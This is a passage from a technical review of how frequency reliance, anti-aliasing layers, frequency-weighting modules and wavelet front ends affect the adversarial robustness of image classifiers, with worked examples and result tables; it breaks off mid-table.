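The researchers scrambled either 30% or 50% of the training images, which came from 50 ImageNet classes, and left the test images unaltered. For each condition, they trained five ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights (seeds) so that the result did not depend on a single seed. They trained a matched set of networks in the same way without scrambling. To measure robustness, they ran PGD attacks at seven limits, from 1/255 to 7/255, plotted accuracy against attack size, and calculated the area under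 the curve.

| Band with intact phases | Robustness compared with matched networks |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lowest with 50% scrambled |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, as in a blur of 1.5 pixels | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, as in blurs of various widths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

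The perturbation spectra confirmed that the models had shifted to relying on the intended bands, so a failed manipulation doesn't explain the human-channel result. The last row rules out another explanation, that the human channel helps only in combination with low frequencies. It also counts against Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that more human-like channels might make networks more robust, at least when the channels are produced this way.

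The brain-guided networks had started from pre-trained weights, so the researchers retrained two of the low-frequency versions from pre-trained weights too. These shifted towards low frequencies about two to four times as much as the brain-guided networks. Yet the version based on frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any brain-guided network. The version based on various blurs was as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital region (LO), which had barely shifted towards low frequencies.

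These gains are a real improvement, though Shao and colleagues call them modest. They match the gains from LO guidance, which gave more robustness in the 2024 study than guidance from V1, V2 or V4. More importantly, the size of the shift doesn't predict the size of the gain. The gain also may not come from low-frequency reliance itself, because scrambled high frequencies resemble noise, and training on noise can protect a network on its own.

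### Is the human channel necessary?

A band could be necessary for robustness even if relying on it more doesn't help. To test this, the researchers reversed the masks to scramble only the human channel, or only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Both lowered robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies lowered it more. They conclude that the human channel is at most weakly necessary.

However, scrambling the band below 3.5 cycles changes the image far more than scrambling the human channel, because the lower band holds about seven times as much energy by the power law fitted to ImageNet. The network could also compensate for a scrambled band by using higher frequencies, which might have lowered its robustness. The test is therefore better evidence against a special role for the human channel than for a special role for the lowest frequencies.

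### The geometric alternative

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its internal representations. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. Photographs of one object from different angles and in different light form a continuous surface in that space, called an object manifold. If the manifolds of different objects are compact and far apart, a small perturbation can't easily push an image from one to another. Patterns that differ between objects but stay the same across views help separate the manifolds. Many of these patterns may be low-frequency, in which case the shift in frequency reliance would be a by-product of separating the manifolds.

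To compare each network's geometry with the brain's, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of 1,000 pictures in both the brain's responses and the network's representations, then correlated the two sets of distances. Networks with imposed frequency preferences were mostly no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks. Strong training on various blurs slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, but far less than brain guidance did. Training with both the human channel and the lowest frequencies came closest to the frequency profile of brain guidance, but did not make networks more robust or more similar to the brain.

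Shao, Ma and colleagues had also found that the loss changes more slowly around each image in brain-guided networks. This smoothness doesn't fully explain their robustness, because they resisted transferred attacks better than networks made equally smooth by a standard penalty on large weights.

The geometric account fits these results, but the 2026 experiments don't test it directly. It may also be circular, since a network whose classes are far apart relative to any small perturbation is robust almost by definition. The account is useful as an explanation only if it identifies a property of the representation that researchers can measure without attacking the network, and if changing that property changes robustness.

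### Objections to the causal test

One objection is that phase scrambling trains a network to use a chosen frequency band but doesn't determine which patterns it uses within that band. Suppose that images of one class contain a one-cycle wave and images of another contain the same wave reversed. A linear classifier can use weights that match the wave or weights shifted from it by 80°. Both classify every image correctly, and the most efficient attack on either is a pure one-cycle wave, so their perturbation spectra are identical. But the second classifier fails under a perturbation only 17% as large ($\cos 80°\approx0.17$). Similarly, a network could rely on the same band as a brain-guided one but use fragile patterns within it. Shao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It supports their conclusion, because if robustness depends on the pattern, relying on the band isn't enough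 to produce it.

They also acknowledge that changing the training images affects the whole network, whereas each brain region contains neurons with many different frequency preferences. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that single units in robust networks had frequency preferences closer to those of monkey V1 neurons than units in non-robust networks. Setting the preferences of individual units might therefore work even though training on scrambled images didn't. The blur layer of Li and colleagues shows that a built-in filter can have effects that training images don't, although such a layer also changes the gradients that training and attacks depend on.

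The size of the attack explains some of the disagreement. If the sizes of the smallest perturbations found by Li and colleagues follow a bell curve, an attack at 2/255 would succeed on about 83% of images for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 25% for the one guided by mouse V1. At 8/255 it would succeed on nearly all images for both, which would hide the benefit. Lu and colleagues tested the developmental diet against gradient attacks only below the smallest limit in the 2026 study, so those tests don't show whether the diet helps against gradient attacks of the sizes used there. But attack size can't explain why networks trained on the human channel became less robust than their matched controls under the same attacks.

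These experiments therefore rule out the simplest causal explanation for the 0.98 correlation, at least for ResNet-18 and this kind of training. Low-frequency reliance may still contribute to adversarial robustness, but it isn't sufficient, and its effect varies with the dataset. None of the methods changes frequency reliance alone, so even the positive results could partly reflect added noise, lost detail or a flatter function. A more decisive experiment would use brain recordings to guide a network's training while penalising any change in its perturbation spectrum. If the network still became more robust, that would show the benefit doesn't require a shift in frequency.

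## Architectures that control aliasing and the mix of low and high frequencies

A designer can also build a frequency preference into a network's layers, so it does not depend on what the network learns. In CNNs, most such designs suppress high frequencies to prevent aliasing or to make the network more robust. In vision transformers, some designs restore high frequencies, because attention tends to smooth them away.

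These changes act on feature maps, the grids of values that pass from layer to layer, and frequency in a feature map can differ from frequency in the image. For example, the finest possible stripes form a row of pixels with values 1, −1, 1, −1. A kernel that subtracts each pixel's neighbour and halves the result leaves this row unchanged, and taking absolute values, which two ReLU units can do together, turns it into 1, 1, 1, 1. The highest image frequency is now a constant feature that indicates fine stripes. A filter inside the network can therefore remove high frequencies without removing the image's fine detail, which a filter on the input cannot do.

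### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before discarding part of it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to do this without giving up max-pooling. Ordinary max-pooling takes the maximum over every small window and then keeps only every second result. Zhang put a blur between these two steps. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 shows the effect, with windows two pixels wide and the weights ¼, ½, ¼:

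| Method | Output | Output after shifting the row by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The same blur also works after a convolution that skips pixels. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, although blurring discards information. By comparison, doubling the number of layers raised accuracy by 1.2 points. The strongest blur also cut the average error on corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%, and helped most against high-frequency corruptions such as noise. Zhang left adversarial robustness to future work.

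Blurring does not remove aliasing completely. A short blur kernel lets some high frequencies through, and *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) points out that the nonlinear steps can bring aliasing back. A network can also give the same answer for shifted images without being free of aliasing. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves perfect shift invariance without any blur by using the content of the feature map to choose which pixels to keep. Stability under shifts is therefore weak evidence of whether attackers exploit aliasing.

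### Cutting high frequencies in the Fourier domain

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, removed the aliases exactly. Their layer, FLC pooling, replaces the usual downsampling and has no settings to tune. To halve the width and height of a feature map, it performs these steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the map.
2. Rearrange the coefficients so that zero frequency is at the centre.
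3. Keep the central half of the coefficients in each direction and discard the rest.
4. Undo the rearrangement and apply the inverse transform, which now gives a map of half the size.

On a row of eight pixels, we can compare what each method does to a wave that the smaller row can represent and to one that it can't:

| Downsampling to four pixels | Strength left in a one-cycle wave | Three-cycle wave appears as a one-cycle wave of strength |
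|---|---|---|
| Keep every second pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Blur with ¼, ½, ¼ first | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| FLC pooling | 1 | 0 |

The sharp cut-off causes ripples, as it does in filtered images. To reduce these ripples, *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) introduces a successor, ASAP, which gradually weakens the higher frequencies before the cut.

### Aliasing and the collapse of single-step adversarial training

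FLC pooling is mainly used in a form of adversarial training that reduces computation by using FGSM. This method perturbs each image with a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, instead of many PGD steps. It avoids most of the computation but can fail abruptly in the middle of training, when accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy under single-step attacks stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

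Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, measured aliasing during this collapse. The measure sums the absolute differences between the spectrum of each downsampled feature map and that of an alias-free version, then averages over the maps. In a Preact-ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD collapsed after about 180 epochs, and aliasing rose sharply at the same time. Stopping training when aliasing exceeded its running median by 33% produced a network with 52.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.1% without early stopping.

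Aliasing is therefore a useful warning sign, but whether it causes the collapse is less clear. Grabinski found less aliasing in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, with a strong negative correlation between aliasing and robustness. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the two groups. Among five networks whose adversarial training succeeded, the ranking runs the other way, if at all:

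| Adversarial training of Preact-ResNet-18 | Aliasing in the second layer | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, with measures against ordinary overfitting | 3.99 | 46.7% |
| "Free" training, which reuses gradients | 5.62 | 48.1% |
| Single-step, stopped by the aliasing rule | 5.78 | 52.4% |
| Single-step, stopped by a PGD test | 6.14 | 39.8% |
| PGD | 6.30 | 56.4% |

The rank correlation here is +0.4, which means little with only five networks but doesn't suggest that less aliasing makes a network more robust. In a small MNIST experiment with single-step training, average pooling had the most aliasing and the highest average robustness of three methods, although results varied greatly between runs.

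Changing the downsampling layer is a better causal test. Grabinski and colleagues did this with single-step training on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

| Preact-ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary downsampling | 90.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary downsampling, stopped early | 82.9% | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| Blur before subsampling | 86.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
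| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% | 36.7% |

In a wider network, FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.1% to 38.4%. On CIFAR-100, where training didn't collapse with either kind of downsampling, the gain was smaller, from 11.1% to 15.4%. An epoch took 34.5 seconds with FLC pooling, compared with 27.3 for ordinary single-step training and 115.4 for PGD training.

Later results show that the protection is incomplete. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* repeats the comparison with three random seeds per network. In one wide network, accuracy under PGD was 23.4 ± 16.4% with ordinary downsampling, 29.7 ± 11.8% with FLC pooling and 37.6 ± 0.2% with ASAP. We would expect a spread of 11.8 points if two of the three FLC runs had succeeded and one had largely collapsed. A Preact-ResNet-18 with ordinary downsampling did not collapse under this training schedule, and FLC pooling improved its accuracy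 under PGD by only 0.6 points. Most of FLC pooling's benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from preventing the collapse.

FLC pooling also fails against larger perturbations. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that it gave 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 0.0% at 16/255. Removing high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images had a similar result, with 47.0% at 8/255 and 0.0% at 16/255. PGD training on those filtered images still reached 28.4% at 16/255, so they contained enough information to train a robust classifier.

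In the same study, the researchers deliberately caused the collapse by adding a faint low-frequency pattern to each image, with a different pattern for each class and a strength of 8/255. Single-step training at a limit of 6/255 then collapsed at about the eighth epoch, but not when the pattern was much fainter or much stronger. When they removed the images' own content along those patterns, so that the two sources of information could not interact, training did not collapse at any setting.

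Their explanation is that a robust network has to combine the easy pattern with harder features of the image, which makes its loss more sharply curved. A single gradient step assumes the loss is nearly straight, so the training attack stops finding damaging perturbations, and the network can go back to using the easy pattern alone. After the collapse, the curvature was 100 times that of a network trained with PGD. The single-step perturbations also moved from low to high frequencies, although the network still relied on the low-frequency patterns. A rise in high-frequency activity can thus be a symptom of the collapse, and the rise in aliasing could be one too.

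### Anti-aliasing without adversarial training

If attacks work mainly by exploiting aliasing, removing it should protect an ordinarily trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, give an example of how an attacker could exploit aliasing. When a layer keeps only every second pixel, the attacker can aim the perturbation at the pixels that remain and use the discarded ones to make it less visible.

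They treated every source of aliasing in the network, including ReLU units. A polynomial of degree $d$ multiplies the highest frequency in a signal by up to $d$, and a polynomial of degree four approximates ReLU well. They therefore enlarged each feature map and blurred it to make room for the new frequencies. They also shifted the values in each map so that at least 60% of them passed through the ReLU instead of becoming zero. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 steps and with their units of attack strength:

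| Network | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ attack, strength 2 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, strength 8 | $\ell_2$ attack, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 38.3% |

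Anti-aliasing alone helps a lot against the weak attack but hardly at all against the stronger $\ell_\infty$ attack. Combined with adversarial training, it slightly lowers accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the kind used in training, but raises accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. On TinyImageNet, the combined network had 47.1% accuracy under the strongest $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 57.0% on clean images.

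Such a small loss is suspicious. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that PGD is a reliable test because every step of their network is differentiable, but a differentiable network can still give an attacker poor gradients, as the collapsed networks above do for single-step attacks. AutoAttack would be a better test because it includes an attack that uses no gradients.

FLC pooling and ASAP gave less encouraging results. Under a strong gradient attack with a perturbation size of only 1/255, ordinarily trained ResNet-50s correctly classified 0.1% of ImageNet images with standard downsampling, 0.5% with FLC pooling and 0.7% with ASAP. Networks without aliasing in their downsampling layers therefore remain almost completely vulnerable, although aliasing may make attacks easier.

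The gains under corruption are more reliable. On CIFAR-10, with five seeds and identical training, ASAP raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 75.7% to 78.9% in a Preact-ResNet-18 and from 71.3% to 71.6% in MobileNet-v2. A ten-point gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the standard ResNet-50 used published weights, while the researchers trained the modified networks themselves.

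### Reweighting low and high frequencies

The Frequency Preference Control Module (FPCM) weakens high frequencies without discarding them. Bu, Huang and Cui designed it in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* after measuring feature maps in a ResNet-18, where the high-frequency part grew with depth and peaked in the last layer of each stage (a group of layers that work at one resolution). They therefore placed a module at the end of each stage.

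The module passes a feature map $x$ through a smooth low-pass filter to obtain $\hat x$, then mixes this with what the filter removed:

$$\mathrm{FPCM}(x)=\alpha\,\hat x+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat x),\qquad \alpha=0.5+0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(W^{\top}x)$$

The network learns $W$, so each channel has its own $\alpha$. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At $\alpha=0.75$, the lowest frequencies keep three times as much amplitude as the highest. The filter's cutoff falls steadily during training, from a half to an eighth of the spectrum's length, so the network receives more detail early on than later. This is the reverse of the developmental visual diet, which starts with blurred images.

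Bu and colleagues added the module to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, without → with module | Accuracy under AutoAttack, without → with module |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 85.1% → 82.9% | 47.4% → 49.3% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.4% → 82.1% | 49.6% → 49.9% |
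| ResNet-18, AWP | 82.7% → 82.8% | 50.2% → 51.3% |
| WRN-34-10, PGD | 85.3% → 86.0% | 51.4% → 51.9% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.7% → 84.6% | 52.3% → 52.9% |
| WRN-34-10, AWP | 85.6% → 85.2% | 53.9% → 55.2% |

The gains are small but consistent. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gained 2.8 points with PGD training and 2.2 with TRADES.

Their own control experiment casts doubt on whether frequency produces these gains. They fixed $\alpha$ at various values in a ResNet-18. At $\alpha=0.5$ the formula reduces to $x/2$, so the module halves every value and leaves the balance of frequencies unchanged. The scores suggest that these networks used TRADES:

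| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES without module | 84.4% | 52.5% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ (mostly high frequencies) | 80.0% | 53.2% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ (no preference) | 81.9% | 53.9% |
| $\alpha=1$ (low frequencies only) | 82.3% | 54.2% |
| Learned $\alpha$ | 81.9% | 54.8% |

If the comparison with TRADES is right, more than half of the gain occurs without changing the balance of frequencies, and even a module that strongly favours high frequencies beats the unmodified network. Favouring low frequencies adds less than a point. Rescaling the features may itself help, for instance by changing how much each block adds to its shortcut.

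Bu and colleagues also take the learned weights as evidence that robust networks favour low frequencies, especially in deep layers. The average $\alpha$ was 0.69, 0.70 and 0.77 in the three stages of a WRN-34-10. But $\alpha$ can't fall below 0.5 under their formula, and if $W$ starts near zero, $\alpha$ starts near 0.75. In that case, training moved the first two stages towards high frequencies.

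The module avoids much of the loss of clean accuracy that input filters cause. Bu and colleagues report that training on low-pass images lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points compared with standard adversarial training. The best such method in their comparison scored 81.1% on clean images and 54.4% under AutoAttack, while FPCM with AWP scored 85.2% and 55.2%. The two methods also train the network differently, so the filter's position can't explain the whole difference. Still, we would expect this result if feature maps can carry fine detail at low frequencies, as in the stripes example.

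### Why attention averages

Suppose that each of $N$ image patches carries a number $x_j$. (In a real transformer it carries a list of numbers, and the same argument applies to each entry.) An attention head, one of several such operations that run side by side in a layer, replaces each number with

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well patches $i$ and $j$ match. The weights are all positive and add up to 1 for each $i$, so every output is an average of the inputs. If all the patches carry the same number, attention leaves it unchanged.

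Differences between patches shrink. If no weight is smaller than $a$, we can write $A_{ij}=a+B_{ij}$, where the $B_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to $1-Na$ for each $i$. The part $a\sum_j x_j$ is the same for every patch, and the rest lies between $(1-Na)$ times the smallest input and $(1-Na)$ times the largest. Therefore

$$\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i\;\le\;(1-Na)\,\big(\max_j x_j-\min_j x_j\big)$$

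For example, if each of four patches gives itself a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, the row 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 after one layer and 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 after two. The average stays at 0.25, but the differences shrink to a fifth with each layer. This is oversmoothing, in which the patches of a deep transformer become hard to tell apart. Bu and colleagues cite Park and Kim (2022) and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) as finding that ViTs reduce high-frequency signals in this way, whereas convolutional networks amplify them.

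"Low-pass filter" is a loose description of this effect. The derivation shows that the constant component remains, but not that slow waves shrink less than fast ones, and in the example all non-constant waves shrink equally. A single head can also raise the frequency. If patches 1 and 3 attend almost entirely to patch 1, and patches 2 and 4 to patch 4, then 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes roughly 1, 0, 1, 0. A layer with several heads can subtract one average from another, and shortcuts carry the original values past the attention step, so real transformers may smooth more slowly than the bound suggests.

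These frequencies are also low for an image. An image 224 pixels square has 14 patches of 16 pixels along each side, so a pattern across patches can make at most 7 cycles. Finer detail is held in the vector that represents each patch. Attention can mix these vectors, but it does not blur the image as a filter on the input would. This derivation therefore does not directly explain the lower-frequency perturbations of ViTs described earlier.

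### Restoring high frequencies and mixing attention with convolution

Wang, Zheng and colleagues counter oversmoothing by giving more weight to high-frequency signals in deep ViTs. A simple way to do this is to enlarge each output's distance from the average $\bar y$ over all patches:

$$y_i'=\bar y+(1+\omega)(y_i-\bar y)$$

With $\omega=1$, the outputs 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 become 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15. Like FPCM, this operation weights a smooth part and the remainder separately, but it favours the remainder.

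Another option is to combine attention with convolution. A convolution can have negative weights, so a kernel such as (½, −½) can remove the constant and keep the differences, which no single attention head can do. A network with both operations can therefore balance smoothing against sharpening. Bu and colleagues designed FPCM with the same complementarity in mind, to give a CNN some of the smoothing that attention provides.

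### Large kernels and filters learned in the Fourier domain

A larger kernel lets a CNN use information from a wider area of the image and select frequencies more precisely. Grabinski's 2025 thesis recounts that early CNNs used kernels up to 11 pixels wide, later ones settled on 3×3, and the success of transformers has since led researchers to try 31×31 and even 61×61. A 61×61 kernel has 3,721 weights per channel, compared with 9 for a 3×3 kernel, so its designers split it into two long rectangles.

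The convolution theorem allows such kernels to be applied with less computation, as a multiplication in the Fourier domain. But a network that learns every Fourier coefficient separately needs as many weights as the feature map has positions. Grabinski's neural implicit frequency filters avoid this by using a small auxiliary network that takes a frequency's coordinates and returns the filter's value there, so the number of weights does not grow with the size of the map. Networks with these filters reached between 90.6% and 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while two earlier designs that ran almost entirely in the Fourier domain reached about 23% and at most 78%.

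These filters could have covered the whole feature map, but the networks mostly learned much smaller ones, typically about 9×9 pixels on ImageNet. That is larger than the usual 3×3 but far smaller than 61×61. This is evidence about which sizes help accuracy, not robustness. Large kernels alone are probably not a defence, since the earlier attacks on full-width networks succeeded on nearly every image at 8/255.

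### Do the two approaches conflict?

The evidence shows that suppressing high frequencies for robustness conflicts with restoring them for accuracy only in some cases. Anti-aliasing removes frequencies that the smaller feature map could not represent correctly, and Zhang's blur improved both accuracy and corruption robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's full method, which also blurs around each ReLU, lowered clean accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on TinyImageNet, so the effect on accuracy depends on the amount of blurring.

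The experiments with FPCM separate two kinds of suppression. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, which shifts weight from high to low frequencies, improved clean accuracy by 2.3 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.0. Narrowing the low-pass filter had the opposite effect on clean accuracy:

| Fixed cutoff setting (smaller removes more) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 49.1% |
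| 0.25 | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| 0.125 | 80.3% | 50.1% |

Here each point of robustness costs about two points of clean accuracy, so this is a real trade-off, though a modest one.

The question remains open for transformers because Bu and colleagues tested only CNNs. Restoring differences between patches might make a ViT easier to attack by also amplifying perturbations, or harder to attack by keeping the classes further apart. One could adversarially train the same ViT with several positive and negative values of $\omega$ and compare the results under AutoAttack.

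### Comparison with the strongest adversarial training

FLC pooling makes single-step adversarial training safer, but it does not replace multi-step training. On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that used FLC pooling and single-step training with models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially robust models. With perturbations limited to 4/255, their network kept 27.3% accuracy under attack, slightly more than an earlier single-step method (26.2%) but less than the best multi-step ResNet-50 (35.0%). On CIFAR-10, FLC pooling with single-step training reached 36.7% under AutoAttack, well below the 47.4% that Bu and colleagues obtained by training a similar network with PGD and no frequency module.

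FPCM builds on stronger training, but its advantage disappears in the largest network tested. In a WRN-70-16, it reached 57.62% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.61% for the best competing method without extra data, a difference of one image in 10,000. Network size mattered more than the module. With AWP and FPCM together, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.3% in ResNet-18 to 55.2% in WRN-34-10, whereas adding the module at a fixed size gained at most 1.9 points on CIFAR-10.

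Grabinski likewise notes that the best entries on RobustBench often use a WRN-70-16 or a larger model. Many successful methods also train on about a million generated images, which multiplies the training time by about twenty. A frequency module requires far less computation, so it would still be useful if its gains added to those from larger models and more data, but the WRN-70-16 result suggests that they may not.

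## Fixed wavelet and Gabor filters at the front of a network

A designer can replace a network's first layers with fixed filters instead of adding a frequency preference to learned layers. Trained CNNs often develop Gabor-like filters in their early layers, so fixing such filters may reduce performance only slightly. Their frequency responses are known exactly, they need no training data, and training can't make them more sensitive to fragile detail. However, training still sets all the later weights, which can amplify whatever passes through the filters.

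### The scattering transform

Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, built an image classifier on a network of fixed wavelets. Each layer convolves its input with wavelets $\psi_\lambda$ of many scales and orientations, takes the modulus (absolute value) of the results, and averages them over a window $\phi$. The next layer applies the same steps to the modulus before averaging. With $\star$ for convolution, the first two layers give

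$$S[\lambda_1]x=|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\phi,\qquad S[\lambda_1,\lambda_2]x=\big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\star\phi$$

A row of four pixels shows why each step is included. Suppose a simple wavelet subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it and halves the result. It turns the row 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0. These values average to zero, as they would for any row, because a wavelet's weights add up to zero. Taking the modulus before averaging gives 0.25, wherever the 1 is in the row.

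Averaging also loses information. The row ½, 0, ½, 0 has the same average brightness as the earlier row and the same first-layer value, 0.25. The second layer separates the two rows by applying the same steps to their first-layer moduli. The earlier row's moduli, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, give 0.125, while the new row's moduli, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, give 0. Bruna and Mallat found that coefficients beyond the second layer had negligible energy.

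Fourier magnitudes also ignore shifts, but they react strongly to small deformations. Stretching an image by 2% turns a wave of 5 cycles into one of 4.9, which hardly matters, but it turns a wave of 100 cycles into one of 98. The coefficient at 100 then drops to almost nothing. A wavelet centred on 100 cycles and an octave wide responds to both waves. If $\tau(u)$ is the distance by which a deformation moves the point $u$, the guarantee for the scattering transform $\Phi$ is

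$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\|\le C\,\|x\|\,\sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)|$$

where $x_\tau$ is the deformed image and $C$ a constant. The right-hand side depends on how unevenly the points move. It is zero for a pure shift and proportional to 0.02 for the 2% stretch.

### Deformations and adversarial perturbations

This guarantee doesn't cover adversarial perturbations, which change pixel values instead of moving them. For example, no deformation can produce a faint checkerboard on a plain grey wall, because moving pixels of equal value leaves the image unchanged.

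A weaker bound does apply to added perturbations. The modulus never increases the difference between two values, and neither do suitably scaled wavelets and averages, so $\Phi(x+\delta)$ is no further from $\Phi(x)$ than $x+\delta$ is from $x$. But a front end that left the image unchanged would satisfy the same bound. Robustness depends on how far apart the classes are after the transform and on how much the later layers amplify differences.

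*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2022) puts a scattering transform in front of a small CNN. With ordinary training, the network scored 76.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.04% under PGD at 8/255. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reports 23.1% for another ordinarily trained scattering network at about the same perturbation limit. The networks differ, but the higher figure probably reflects a failed attack. Yan and colleagues also ran two of AutoAttack's stronger gradient attacks, but they report those results only for the adversarially trained networks.

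### Keeping only a few wavelet coefficients

A different front end keeps the largest wavelet coefficients of an image and sets the rest to zero. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, start from a linear classifier $w\cdot x$. As with the checkerboard classifier, the worst perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ follows the sign of each weight, and it changes the output by

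$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

If the front end keeps $K$ of the image's $N$ coefficients, only the part of $w$ built from those $K$ patterns, $P_Kw$, still affects the output, and the worst damage falls to $\varepsilon\|P_Kw\|_1$.

Take a row of eight pixels with the values 0.8 in the left half and 0.2 in the right half. Two Haar patterns describe it exactly, the constant and the difference between halves. Let the weights be 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, which give an output of 1.2. The part of $w$ made from the two patterns is 0.5 at each pixel on the left and −0.5 on the right. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacks have these effects:

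| Front end | Attack | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the signs of $w$ | 0.8 |
| Keeps two coefficients | Follows the signs of $w$ | 0.2 |
| Keeps two coefficients | Follows the signs of $P_Kw$ | 0.4 |

An attacker who ignores the front end loses three quarters of the damage, while one who adapts to it loses only half.

The calculation assumes that the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients are largest. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that the kept set stays the same if

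$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}>2\max_k\|\psi_k\|_1$$

where $\lambda$ is the magnitude of the smallest kept coefficient and each pattern $\psi_k$ has unit length. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.85 and the largest norm is 2.83, so the condition holds for $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. It is sufficient but not necessary. Here the attacker can't change the set until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.24.

Both the condition and the damage favour localised patterns, because these have small $\ell_1$ norms. In a 1,024-pixel image, a checkerboard of unit length has an $\ell_1$ norm of 32, while the finest Haar wavelet, with four pixels of ±½, has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2.

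Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, for classifiers with random weights, the front end reduces the damage from an attack that ignores it to about $K/N$ of what it would otherwise be. An attack adapted to the front end does more damage, by a factor of at most a power of $\log N$, provided that no kept pattern's $\ell_1$ norm grows faster than $\log N$. Coarse wavelets don't meet this condition. The coarsest ones cover the whole image and have a norm of $\sqrt N$, like the checkerboard, and photographs have most of their energy in coarse patterns. Trained weights aren't random either, and a classifier trained on sparse images may put much of its weight on the patterns the front end keeps. The theorem therefore explains how the defence could work, but experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

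### How a front end can hide its weakness

Attacks such as PGD rely on gradients computed through the front end, and two common features disrupt those gradients. A discarded coefficient has zero gradient because changing it has no effect until it is large enough to be kept. If the front end adds noise, the gradient differs at every evaluation. PGD may therefore fail even when damaging perturbations exist. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) as having broken many earlier preprocessing defences that protected networks only by disrupting gradients.

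An evaluator can adapt the attack to the front end. If part of the front end has no useful gradient, the evaluator runs the real front end on the forward pass but calculates the gradient as if it were a simpler function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. If the front end adds noise, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws. The evaluator should also check that accuracy falls to zero as the limit on the perturbation's size grows, and that running the attack for more iterations never weakens it.

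Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three ways of passing gradients through the front end. They used a four-layer CNN for MNIST digits, kept 3.5% of the coefficients (about 27 of 784) and report the most damaging version of each attack. Pixel changes could reach 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|
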